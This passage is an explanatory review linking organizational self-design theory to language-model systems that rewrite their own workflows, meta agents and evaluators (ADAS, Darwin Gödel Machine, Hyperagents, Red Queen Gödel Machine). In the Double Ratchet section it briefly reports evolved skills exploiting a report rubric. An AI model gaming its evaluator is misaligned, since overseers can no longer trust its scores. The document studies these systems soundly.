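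Mohrman, Mohrman and Tenkasi (1996), in *The Discipline of Organization Design*, give another reason for continual redesign. Knowledge about design is "spotty", so people have to learn as they carry out a change and revise the design as they learn. They also note that a snapshot of an organization shows little about which features of its design contribute to results. This is a problem for much of the research on fit, which compared firms at a single point in time.

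### Evidence and costs

Hedberg and colleagues cite some evidence for individual prescriptions. In a 1975 study of 21 companies, Peter Grinyer and David Norburn found no evidence that firms with agreed objectives, clear roles or formal planning did better financially. Firms that relied on informal communication and used more varied information did do better. Sten Jönsson studied Swedish investment development companies and found that unbalanced resources and crises drove their growth, while companies that grew smoothly were more concerned with protecting past gains.

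A correlation across 21 companies cannot show that informal communication caused the better results, since success may have allowed those firms to be less formal. The case studies of organizations in crisis show how rigid organizations fail, but not that flexible ones succeed. Hedberg and colleagues acknowledged that few organizations resembled tents, so they had little opportunity to study organizations that followed all six prescriptions.

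Hedberg and colleagues also acknowledged that when responsibilities keep shifting, inexperienced people make naive mistakes and skilled people train for jobs that others already do well. Members spend effort undoing what they have just achieved, and they set aside the best solution they know to try worse ones. Hedberg and colleagues held that the benefit of avoiding revolutions outweighs these drawbacks. But the work they cite for that claim is a theoretical model of how decentralized decision makers learn, not a comparison of real firms.

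Redesign can also have unexpected drawbacks. Mohrman and colleagues studied organizations that required their expert support groups to fund themselves by selling services to business units. The managers wanted the experts to be more responsive, but did not foresee that units competing for limited resources would stop sharing information and learning from one another.

Another criticism is that loose structure may obstruct learning. *Structure and Learning in Self-Managed Teams* argues that "bureaucratic" teams can learn better because clear roles and rules make it easier to share information without conflict. If so, a team may need some fixed structure to question the rest. *Self-managing organizations*, a review of research on radically decentralized firms, concludes that scholarly understanding of them "remains limited" despite extensive earlier work. The case for self-design is therefore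 better at identifying rigidity than at providing tested ways to fix it.

### Networks that chose their own structure

Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence divided problems among cooperating programs, or agents. They faced a practical version of Hedberg and colleagues' problem, because a division of labour that suited one workload could be slow for another.

*An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change* (So and Durfee, 1993) lists four tasks that at least one member of a self-designing network must be able to perform. That member monitors how well the structure works, including the work of reorganizing. If performance crosses a threshold, it generates alternative structures. It then evaluates these and the current structure by the same measure, and puts the best one in place while the network continues to work.

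So and Durfee cite a 1983 paper by Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser as the model of a top-down approach, in which one powerful agent monitors the whole network, designs the alternatives and imposes its choice on the other agents. Corkill and Lesser worked on networks that tracked vehicles from scattered sensors. Each agent might cover its own patch of ground and compare results with its neighbours, or all of them might report to a central agent. Self-design meant choosing between such arrangements as conditions changed.

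The alternative is to let each agent act on what it knows about its own neighbourhood. It can take on work, shed work or change how it operates, and its neighbours may adjust in response. The network's new structure emerges from these local decisions.

### Agents that split and merge

Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser took this local approach in *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (1990). A production system is a program made of if-then rules. The researchers distributed a program's rules among agents that had to produce results within a time limit.

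Agents reorganize when their load changes. When an agent has too much work to meet the time limit, it splits into two agents that can apply different rules in parallel. When the load falls, agents merge and free the hardware they no longer need. Suppose an agent with 60 rules has to answer each request within two seconds, and a surge of requests pushes its response time to three seconds. It might split into two agents with 30 rules each, which would merge again when the surge passes.

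Splitting is harder than copying, because one rule may depend on the result of another that now belongs to a different agent. Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992), in *Organization self-design of distributed production systems*, therefore gave the agents "organizational knowledge," a representation of which agents might need to interact and which had to. The two operations, decomposition and composition, change both the number of agents and how the rules are distributed among them. In simulations, the agents adapted to changing demand. The simulations provide evidence about speed and hardware use, but they did not test whether the agents could improve the rules, let alone reconsider the time limit.

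### When a larger organization pays

So and Durfee used a deliberately simple task, adding N numbers, to work out when a network should use more agents. Let τ be the time one agent needs to process a number and δ the time a message takes. An agent working alone needs Nτ. In a binary tree, each agent splits its numbers in half and passes the halves down, until the agents at the bottom have two numbers each. The sums then travel back up.

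If messages are faster than processing (δ < τ), each extra level of the tree adds 2δ + 2τ, and the total time is

T = 2δ(log₂N − 1) + 2τ log₂N

If messages are slower (δ > τ), an agent spends more time waiting for its subordinates, and the total becomes

T = 3δ(log₂N − 1) + τ(log₂N + 1)

The table applies these formulas with τ = 1.

| Numbers to add | One agent | Tree, fast messages (δ = 0.5) | Tree, slow messages (δ = 2) |
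|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| 64 | 64 | 17 | 37 |

For four numbers, the tree is slower in both cases. For 16, which arrangement is faster depends on the speed of messages, so a network that was right to use a tree might have to return to a single agent if its connections slowed down. The formulas leave out the time it takes to switch structures, so a network that expects only a few more tasks might do better to keep the slower arrangement.

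So and Durfee used response time as their only measure. They planned to add others, such as reliability and the number of tasks completed in a given time. The researchers would have chosen these measures, and the network would then have searched for a structure that did well on them.

### Choosing roles to meet a specification

Later, *The Use of Organizational Self-Design to Coordinate Multiagent Systems* (Kamboj, 2009) gave agents more to decide by extending splitting and merging to tasks they can complete in several ways, with different quality and cost. In one example, the original agent creates two others at time 5, two more join at times 68 and 72, and two of the five merge at time 122.

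The specification that the agents have to meet helps to determine which roles exist. Kamboj gives the example of a task with four possible methods:

| Method | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |

If the result must have a quality of at least 15 and cost no more than 30, and the agents may use only one method, they need roles only for methods 2 and 3. If they may combine methods and add up the quality, methods 3 and 4 together give a quality of 25 for a cost of 25, so method 4 gets a role too. Method 1 gets no role in either case because it costs too much. A role for method 1 would make sense if the user raised the cost limit to 50, but the agents cannot raise it themselves.

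Ramachandra Kota, Nicholas Gibbins and Nicholas Jennings developed another decentralized method in 2012. Their agents used their own history of interactions to decide which working relationships to change. The agents made these changes to allocate tasks better, but they did not choose how to measure the improvement.

### What computing took from self-design

The main systems differed in who redesigned the organization and how much of it could change, but none could revise the standard for judging a new structure.

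| System | What it monitored | What could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corkill and Lesser | The network's performance and each agent's activities | Who did which part of the work, and who communicated with whom | The measure of the network's performance |
| Ishida and colleagues | Load | The number of agents and the rules each one held | The time limit, and the aim of freeing spare hardware |
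| So and Durfee | Performance, compared with a threshold | The division of the task, the number of agents, their roles and their links | Response time as the measure |
| Kamboj | Deadlines, workload and failures | The number of agents and their roles | The required quality and the limits on cost |

The computing research shares a name with the theory of Hedberg and colleagues, but its reasoning is closer to contingency theory. Kamboj starts from that theory's principle that no single way of organizing is best. So and Durfee's cycle resembles Donaldson's account of how firms regain fit. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) reviewed the wider field in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* and listed roles, behaviours, locations, contacts and overall structure among the things agents can change. They described an agent organization's common goals as existing outside the objectives of any individual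 agent.

Engineers had good reason to keep the criteria fixed. A network that relaxed its own time limit whenever it was overloaded would have met every deadline but been useless to anyone who needed the answer in two seconds. Hedberg and colleagues had a different risk in mind, that the two-second limit might be obsolete. These networks had no way to discover that, and no members who could complain about it. Agachan and colleagues note that programmers of classical agent systems fixed in code how a component responded to authority, so it received a task and returned a result. An agent built on a language model can object to the deadline in plain words, but the objection changes nothing unless the surrounding software or a person can act on it.

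## Language-model systems that rewrite their own roles, connections and code

The agent networks of the 1990s could make only the changes their programmers had provided for, such as splitting one agent into two. A language model can write a structure nobody listed in advance, because roles and connections are now text. For example, a prompt describes a reviewer agent's job, and a few lines of code determine whether that agent sees the plan it is reviewing.

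Researchers who let a model rewrite a program often call that program a single agent, but it may make many model calls, with one drafting an answer, another criticizing it and a third choosing between drafts. Editing the program then changes the roles and connections of a small collective. However, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these systems still largely lack the ability to turn a diagnosed failure into new roles or a new topology.

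### The propose-and-score loop

The systems that do redesign themselves nearly all use the same loop:

1. A meta agent reads earlier versions and their results, and writes a variant.
2. The variant attempts a set of tasks.
3. An evaluator scores the results.
4. The system keeps the variant, discards it or stores it for later use.
5. The loop starts again, until the budget runs out.

Suppose a coding team solves 24 of 60 tasks, a variant with a second reviewer solves 27, and a variant without a planner solves 19. A system that keeps only its best version would discard the variant without a planner, but a system with an archive might store it because a later change could make it better than the other two.

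*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) writes the loop compactly. Let A be the archive of variants and their scores. In round t,

f(t) ~ Π(· | φ(A)), s(t) = eval(f(t)), and the pair (f(t), s(t)) joins A

Here φ selects which earlier variants the meta agent sees, Π is the meta agent, f(t) is the variant it writes, and eval is the evaluator. Over the past few years, researchers have let their systems edit more and more of f, and then Π as well.

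The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated, tested and modified its own problem-solving heuristics. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. In the newer systems, an automatic score replaces this manual work, so they can run for hundreds of rounds without anyone watching each one.

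### From connections to whole workflows

GPTSwarm, a system from 2024, can learn which connections between agents to keep. With d possible connections there are 2^d patterns, more than a billion when d is 30, so GPTSwarm learns a probability for each connection instead of testing every pattern. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the procedure. Every connection starts with a probability of 0.5. In each round, GPTSwarm samples a pattern, runs it on a batch of questions and scores each answer 0 or 1. It then adjusts the probabilities to make successful patterns more likely.

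*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) states the aim as finding the probabilities θ that maximize the expected score u of a sampled pattern G:

max over θ of E[u(G)], where G is drawn using θ

To estimate whether to raise or lower a connection's probability p, the method multiplies each pattern's score by 1 − p if the pattern includes the connection and by −p if it doesn't, then takes the average. Suppose p is 0.5, a pattern with the connection scores 0.8 and one without it scores 0.6. The average is (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.05, so p rises a little.

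Learning the connections between agents can limit the damage from bad ones. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), GPTSwarm brought a team's performance in an adversarial test back toward that of a single agent. But *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that this method improved teams' efficiency, by removing connections, more than their task performance. Rewriting the prompts with the paper's own method improved performance more. Later methods include AgentPrune, which deletes connections to save tokens, and G-Designer, which generates connections to suit each task.

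In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) let a model rewrite the whole workflow, an approach now called ADAS after the paper's title. A meta agent running on GPT-4 describes a new design, writes it as a Python function and checks twice that the design is novel. If the function crashes during testing, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. The design and its score then go into an archive.

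On a set of logic puzzles, the best design used several expert critics to refine each answer. It combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first. In separate searches on other benchmarks, the best designs scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, compared with 65.8 for the best human design, and 53.4% on math, compared with 39.0%. The gain was smaller on graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the underlying model lacked the necessary knowledge, which could not be supplied by rearranging calls to it.

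*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) made the search more systematic. It keeps a tree in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit, and it records whether each edit helped. It usually extends workflows with high scores but sometimes returns to weaker ones or to the original template. To reduce testing, it runs the template five times and selects the problems on which the scores vary most, since a problem that every version solves doesn't help to compare them. Across six benchmarks, AFlow scored 5.7% higher on average than human designs and 19.5% higher than earlier automated methods. *FlowScout* (2026) applies the same kind of tree search to workflows that use tools. If a workflow calls the wrong tool, the search may add or revise a step.

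All these systems take the evaluator as an input. AFlow's formal aim is to find the workflow W that maximizes G(W, T) for a given evaluation function G and task T. The meta agent in ADAS is also fixed, and Hu and colleagues suggested improving it as future work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most real changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark and adds an archive of past versions that resembles an evolving population.

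The system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. It uses a fixed prompt to generate a proposal for one general improvement, based on the parent's code and the record of a task the parent attempted. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and only agents that can still edit code enter the archive. Promising agents then attempt more tasks.

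Over 80 rounds, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the full-benchmark score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained finer editing tools. They also began making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best, which added a reviewer role that the original agent didn't have.

These absolute scores are out of date because the system ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. But the improvements carried over to a model the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so its improvements were not specific to one benchmark.

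Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains levelled off early, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. The skill carries over because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own program.

### Hyperagents

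In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence on coding. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself. It starts with only an instruction to modify any part of the code, without the fixed prompt for suggesting improvements.

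The algorithm first scores the initial hyperagent and puts it in the archive. In each round it samples parents, and each parent writes a modified copy of itself using the archive and past results. The algorithm then scores the copy and stores it if the code is valid. An agent's weight in the choice of parents is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of its valid children. If m is 0.55, an agent that scores 0.60 and has four children gets a weight of 0.12. One that scores 0.40 and has none gets 0.18, so the weaker agent is more likely to become the next parent.

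Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agent wrote rewards for walking during training, and in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

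| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates how much the agent's judgement improved. A coin flip would get about half the decisions right, but the initial agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. An existing AI reviewer's score of 0.630 is a more useful comparison. Hyperagents also had higher medians than the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

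The format problem also affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 in paper review probably means that most runs never produced usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of how well those agents judged papers. The robot task is more informative. There the fixed meta agent improved from 0.060 to 0.213, but the editable one reached 0.372.

The researchers tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved by moving evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The median gain was 0.0 with the initial meta agent and 0.630 with evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

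The evolved meta agents had acquired a tracker that compares scores across rounds and a memory for hypotheses and plans. Some of the gain again came from fixing the output format, which was also faulty in the initial grader. The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing and had 200 rounds. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the system learned to improve faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can eventually reach a higher level.

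### Escher-Loop

*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) again separates the two jobs, but uses two populations that both evolve. Task agents are programs that solve a problem. Optimizers, in this experiment, are programs that write prompts instructing a language model to improve other programs, including other optimizers.

In each round, several optimizers receive the same task agents and each produces a new one, which a task function scores. The system can't compare optimizers by how much they raise the score, because early optimizers work on weak task agents that are easy to improve and later ones work on strong task agents. Instead, it treats each round as a set of matches. The optimizer whose task agent scores higher wins, and the system updates both ratings with the Elo method from chess. Ratings start at 1200. Between equally rated optimizers, the winner gains 16 points and the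 loser drops 16. Against a lower-rated opponent, an optimizer gains less for a win and loses more for a defeat. Finally, one optimizer rewrites a sample of the others into a new optimizer, which joins the population.

The researchers used three geometry problems, including placing as many points as possible in eleven dimensions under spacing rules and fitting 26 circles in a square with the largest possible total radius. The table shows mean scores for these two problems, where 1.0 roughly matches a fixed reference solution.

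| Version | Spacing points | Packing circles |
|---|---|---|
| One handcrafted optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Fixed pool of 50 optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving optimizers, random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Evolving optimizers, equal ratings | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the point problem, both evolving the optimizers and the ratings seem to matter. On circle packing, a fixed pool of optimizers did just as well, so evolving them doesn't always help. Each reduced version was run only three times, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

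The optimizers changed how they searched. One learned to detect stalled progress and then show the model more varied programs instead of the current best. Liu and colleagues cite Argyris and Schön to explain the idea behind such changes, writing that a successful organization develops its structure and decision-making logic as well as its immediate output. The comparison fits what Escher-Loop does, but it leaves out the part of the theory that concerns goals.

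### What the three systems can edit

An appendix to *Hyperagents* lists the program's editable and fixed parts, and the descriptions of the other two systems make similar lists possible.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The benchmark, the underlying models, the prompt for suggesting improvements, the rules for the archive and the choice of parents |
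| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent, including their prompts, tools, memory, control flow and number of model calls | The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and, in the main runs, the choice of parents |
| Escher-Loop | The task agents and the optimizers that rewrite them | The task function f, the rules for sampling and rating, the underlying models and the computing budget |

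As Zhang and colleagues point out, every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. But the parts in the right-hand column don't all matter equally. A fixed number of rounds limits how long the search can last, not its direction. The evaluator comes much closer to determining the direction, because it ranks any two versions that score differently.

### Learning to learn, with the same standard

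In the notation for the two loops, the learning rule L changes action rules and structure but not the governing variables G. ADAS uses a fixed L, because one unchanging meta agent writes every variant. Hyperagents and Escher-Loop change L as well:

L(t+1) = M(L(t), G(t), o(t)), while G(t+1) = G(t)

Here o(t) is the record of results, and M is whatever process revises the learning rule L. In *Hyperagents*, M is the meta agent rewriting itself, while in *Escher-Loop* it is one optimizer rewriting others. The transfer test in *Hyperagents* is good evidence that L can improve, since the same meta agent did better on a task it had never seen.

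This is deutero-learning in the broad sense of learning to learn. It is more limited than the inquiry into the 275 sign-offs, which could change the values that kept people silent. A hyperagent that starts to keep records has improved its method of inquiry, but no version of it could act on a doubt about the evaluator.

In Escher-Loop, f determines the winner of every match, so the underlying standard stays the same even though an optimizer has to keep improving to hold its place in the ratings. The ratings are like the support desk's satisfaction target, which changed each period by a formula that nobody examined.

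Parent selection is a harder case because it determines which versions have descendants. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit this rule too. If the new rule only changes the balance between high scores and untried ideas, it is a better method of search. But a rule that chose parents for their short, readable code would replace the standard in practice, even if the evaluator kept producing the same scores.

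*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. The survey classifies systems by what they improve and who checks the improvement. It acknowledges that this classification doesn't cover whether the criterion is still the right one.

### New criteria inside the fixed frame

Such systems can change their standards as well as their methods. At first, a hyperagent's instructions for paper review told the model little more than to be rigorous. Later versions had several stages of evaluation, with checklists, decision rules and explicit criteria. If a human reviewer replaced a vague idea of quality with a new list of what a good paper needs, Argyris and Schön might well call it double-loop learning.

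Robot reward design is an even clearer case, because there the task agent's job is to write goals for another learner. The hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that taught the robot to stand tall, whereas Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that taught it to jump, which raises the torso higher. The robot learned a different goal, which no person had suggested.

A hyperagent can also set targets for itself that its evaluator doesn't measure. In one run, the evaluator scored only how accurately the program predicted conference decisions. Version 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted only 25% of papers, while version 64 was right 61% of the time and accepted 53%. The program recorded in its memory that version 55 was too harsh and version 64 had the best balance, and it planned to combine their strengths. After a later version accepted nearly everything, the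 program set a target of 62–64% accuracy and a rejection rate of 55–65%.

These are real changes of criteria at the level of the reviewer, the robot or the meta agent, and they can affect people, such as an author whose paper fails a new checklist. At the level of the whole system, they are still means to higher test scores. The target for rejections could influence which variants the meta agent wrote, but the choice of parents depended on the scores. A reward for jumping survives because the test measures torso height. If the test measured stability instead, the same search would probably abandon that reward.

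The difference would show if a new criterion were better than the standard used to judge it. Suppose a hyperagent developed a check that found serious errors in 10 of 100 papers, and the conference had accepted all 10. If the hyperagent rejected those papers, its accuracy would fall by up to 10 percentage points, and it would become less likely to have descendants. People who saw the same errors could ask whether the conference's past decisions are a good measure of quality. The hyperagent could write that question in its memory, but it could not change the labels used to score it.

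## Systems that revise the evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) loosened the restriction on hyperagents by letting the evaluator change along with the agents. Of the self-improving systems built so far, it has the strongest claim to double-loop learning.

The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which species evolve against one another instead of toward a fixed standard. The researchers also had a practical reason to change the evaluator, since a fixed one can stop distinguishing between candidates. In one test, they kept the same reviewer throughout a search for better paper-writing agents. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer guide the search.

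### How the evaluator changes

Like Hyperagents, the system keeps an archive of programs that rewrite themselves. Each program contains several roles, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and a meta agent that can edit them all. The search runs in epochs:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which serves as the evaluator for the whole epoch.
2. Meta agents write new versions of the program, and the frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the papers that their writers produce.
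3. Meanwhile, the system tests the new versions' reviewers on an anchor, in this case a fixed set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
4. At the end of the epoch, the best of these challengers replaces the frozen reviewer if it does better on the anchor. In a tie, the incumbent stays.
5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

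To compare reviewers, the system uses a cautious estimate called best-belief. If reviewer e has judged S anchor papers correctly and F incorrectly, then

BB(e) = the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible true accuracy is, given those results. Taking the 5th percentile means the true accuracy is probably higher than the estimate. The table applies the formula to three invented reviewers.

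| Reviewer | Correct on the anchor | Accuracy so far | Best-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.73 |
| First challenger | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Second challenger | 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.84 |

The first challenger may just have been lucky, so it would not replace the incumbent. The second would.

### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers by writer A, and then a stricter reviewer takes over and accepts 12 of 20 papers by writer B. Writer A appears to be better, but the new reviewer might accept only 8 of A's papers. Scaling down the old scores would not fix this, because the two reviewers may also disagree about which papers are good.

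Each score therefore lists the reviewers that affected it. When the system replaces a reviewer, it deletes only the scores that depended on that reviewer. It keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can judge them if the search returns to the writer that produced them. It also keeps results that no reviewer influenced, such as whether a program passed its tests.

In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing reviewers hardly changed the ranking of agents, and the correlation between the rankings before and after a replacement stayed at 0.90 or higher. When the old scores were erased, the ranking changed permanently, although the leading family of agents survived.

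Rescoring takes a lot of computation, so the system can replace the reviewer only after 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on evaluations. This limits the total number of records rescored in a run to at most twice the number of evaluations. If the system could replace the reviewer after every evaluation, the total would grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

### Results in coding, writing and robot control

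The main baseline was a version of Hyperagents with a more efficient search method and frozen evaluators. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, had only 28 held-out tasks. The Red Queen system's coder passed 23 of them (82.1%) and the baseline's coder passed 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, with 166 held-out tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

In both cases, executable tests still scored the coders, and the changing reviewer only added a second opinion. On DeepSWE, that opinion was of little use for most of the search. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the tests, along with nearly all of those that passed. The final reviewer accepted 21% of the failing changes and 35% of the passing ones, but the system had already generated the winning coder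 after only three replacements. The gain may have come more from code that the coder and reviewer shared, since improvements to one role could also help the other.

In paper writing, no test can score the output, so the reviewer's verdicts were the only guide. Afterwards, a panel of four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The table shows the percentage each reviewer accepted.

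| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reviewer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Baseline search's reviewer | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen system's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The search that produced the best writer used about five times as many tokens as the baseline, but most of the advantage had already appeared with similar token use. The advantage also remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with means of 25.7% for the baseline and 43.7% for the best writer. This is good evidence that the best writer's papers appealed more to AI reviewers, but much weaker evidence that they were better, because no human expert judged them and the four reviewers' acceptance rates for them ranged from 5% to 86%.

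A third experiment changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. It reused the robot task from Hyperagents, with walking during the search and jumping in the final test. The researchers added progressively wider obstacles to the walking task after 20 and 50 evaluations. Agents from the search with obstacles reached a mean score of 0.365, compared with 0.306 for a search that used only the original walking task. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five without them. The researchers had fixed the schedule for adding obstacles in advance, so nothing that happened during the search changed the standard.

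### A reviewer that favored AI-written papers

Language models often prefer text written by models, a bias known as self-preference. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of the AI-written papers in the table. Yet it was the most accurate reviewer on the human-written papers, at 88%. The anchor contained no AI-written papers, so it could not reveal or penalize the bias.

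Iacob and colleagues dealt with this by adding an adversarial objective to the Red Queen system. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the displaced reviewer had accepted. In the next epoch, it rewards challengers for rejecting them. Leaving aside the adjustment for small samples, a reviewer's score becomes

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of weak anchor papers it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers it rejects.

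Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 90% of the good papers, rejects 84% of the weak ones and rejects 20% of the AI-written ones. Its score is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.71. A stricter reviewer accepts 80% of the good papers, rejects 88% of the weak ones and rejects 80% of the AI-written ones. It scores higher, at 0.40 + 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.82, although it is less accurate on the anchor. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 0.50.

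The search selected a reviewer whose instructions included the warning "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." This reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those by the Red Queen writers. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 84% for the system's best reviewer before the change.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody established that they were. The objective also rewards reviewers for rejecting every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted, including any that deserved it. The new reviewer is clearly stricter with AI-written papers, but the change may have replaced a bias in their favor with a bias against them.

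### What changed, and who changed it

The first reviewers had only a short instruction to read the paper and accept or reject it, but later ones had detailed criteria that no person had written. In mathematics, where the agents wrote and graded Olympiad proofs, a grader developed its own rubric for awarding points. These are changes of measure in the fourfold distinction between level, measure, content and revision rule, and they determined which writers and provers had descendants.

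A new reviewer took over because it agreed better with a fixed set of labels, the anchor. The anchor is the higher standard, and each new reviewer is a better means of matching it. Iacob and colleagues prove that the replacements must end. If the anchor has N equally weighted items and the system scores every candidate on all of them, each replacement must get at least one more item right than its predecessor, so there can be at most N replacements.

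| Part of the standard | Who changed it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's criteria | Meta agents wrote them, and the anchor determined which survived |
| The labels in the anchor | Nobody; the researchers chose them before the search |
| The rule for replacing a reviewer | Nobody; the researchers wrote it |
| The adversarial objective and its weights | The researchers added them, and the system collected the papers |
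| The obstacles in the walking task | The researchers, on a fixed schedule |

The adversarial objective comes closest to double-loop learning. It introduced a new norm, that AI-written papers should not be judged more leniently than human-written ones, and gave up some accuracy on the anchor to meet it. But the researchers were the ones who knew about the bias, decided that it mattered and chose how much weight to give it, so the learning belongs to them and their system together.

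The researchers acknowledge this limit in *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the project. They write that the anchor prevents drift but ties the evaluator to whatever the labels can already measure. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding richer objectives. In Simon's terms, the system would then satisfice on the anchor instead of maximizing it, which would leave room for other goals, though someone would still have to supply them.

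### An anchor of ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller anchor. Its system, Double Ratchet, evolves a metric and a set of agent skills together. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The search favors combinations that agree with ten reference examples and with the consensus on unlabeled outputs. A second set of labeled examples, withheld from the search, serves as an audit.

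The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill search guided by correct answers or the best available rubric. Using its evolved metric, Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of their improvement on programming, database queries and report writing. A few labels can evidently replace a lot of feedback when the standard is easy to recognize from examples.

Those few labels mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that found nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, some evolved skills exploited the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and one new detector fixed it. The system revised its measure, but it relied on a judge outside the loop to recognize the failure.

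### Agents that choose what to improve

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let agents edit their own software and retrain their underlying model. The environment accepted any change that ran properly, without using a score to choose between versions, and the modified agent carried out the next round. Each run started with the model Qwen3.8-27B and very simple software, and lasted up to ten three-hour rounds.

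The researchers varied how much they told the agent about its goal. In the first condition, the goal was open-ended, and the agent had to choose a direction and find its own evidence of progress. In the second, they named a broad capability, either reasoning, knowledge or tool use. In the third, they named a benchmark and let the agent request its score. The table shows the results, in percent, when agents improved themselves. For the runs with benchmark feedback, it gives only the score on the target benchmark.

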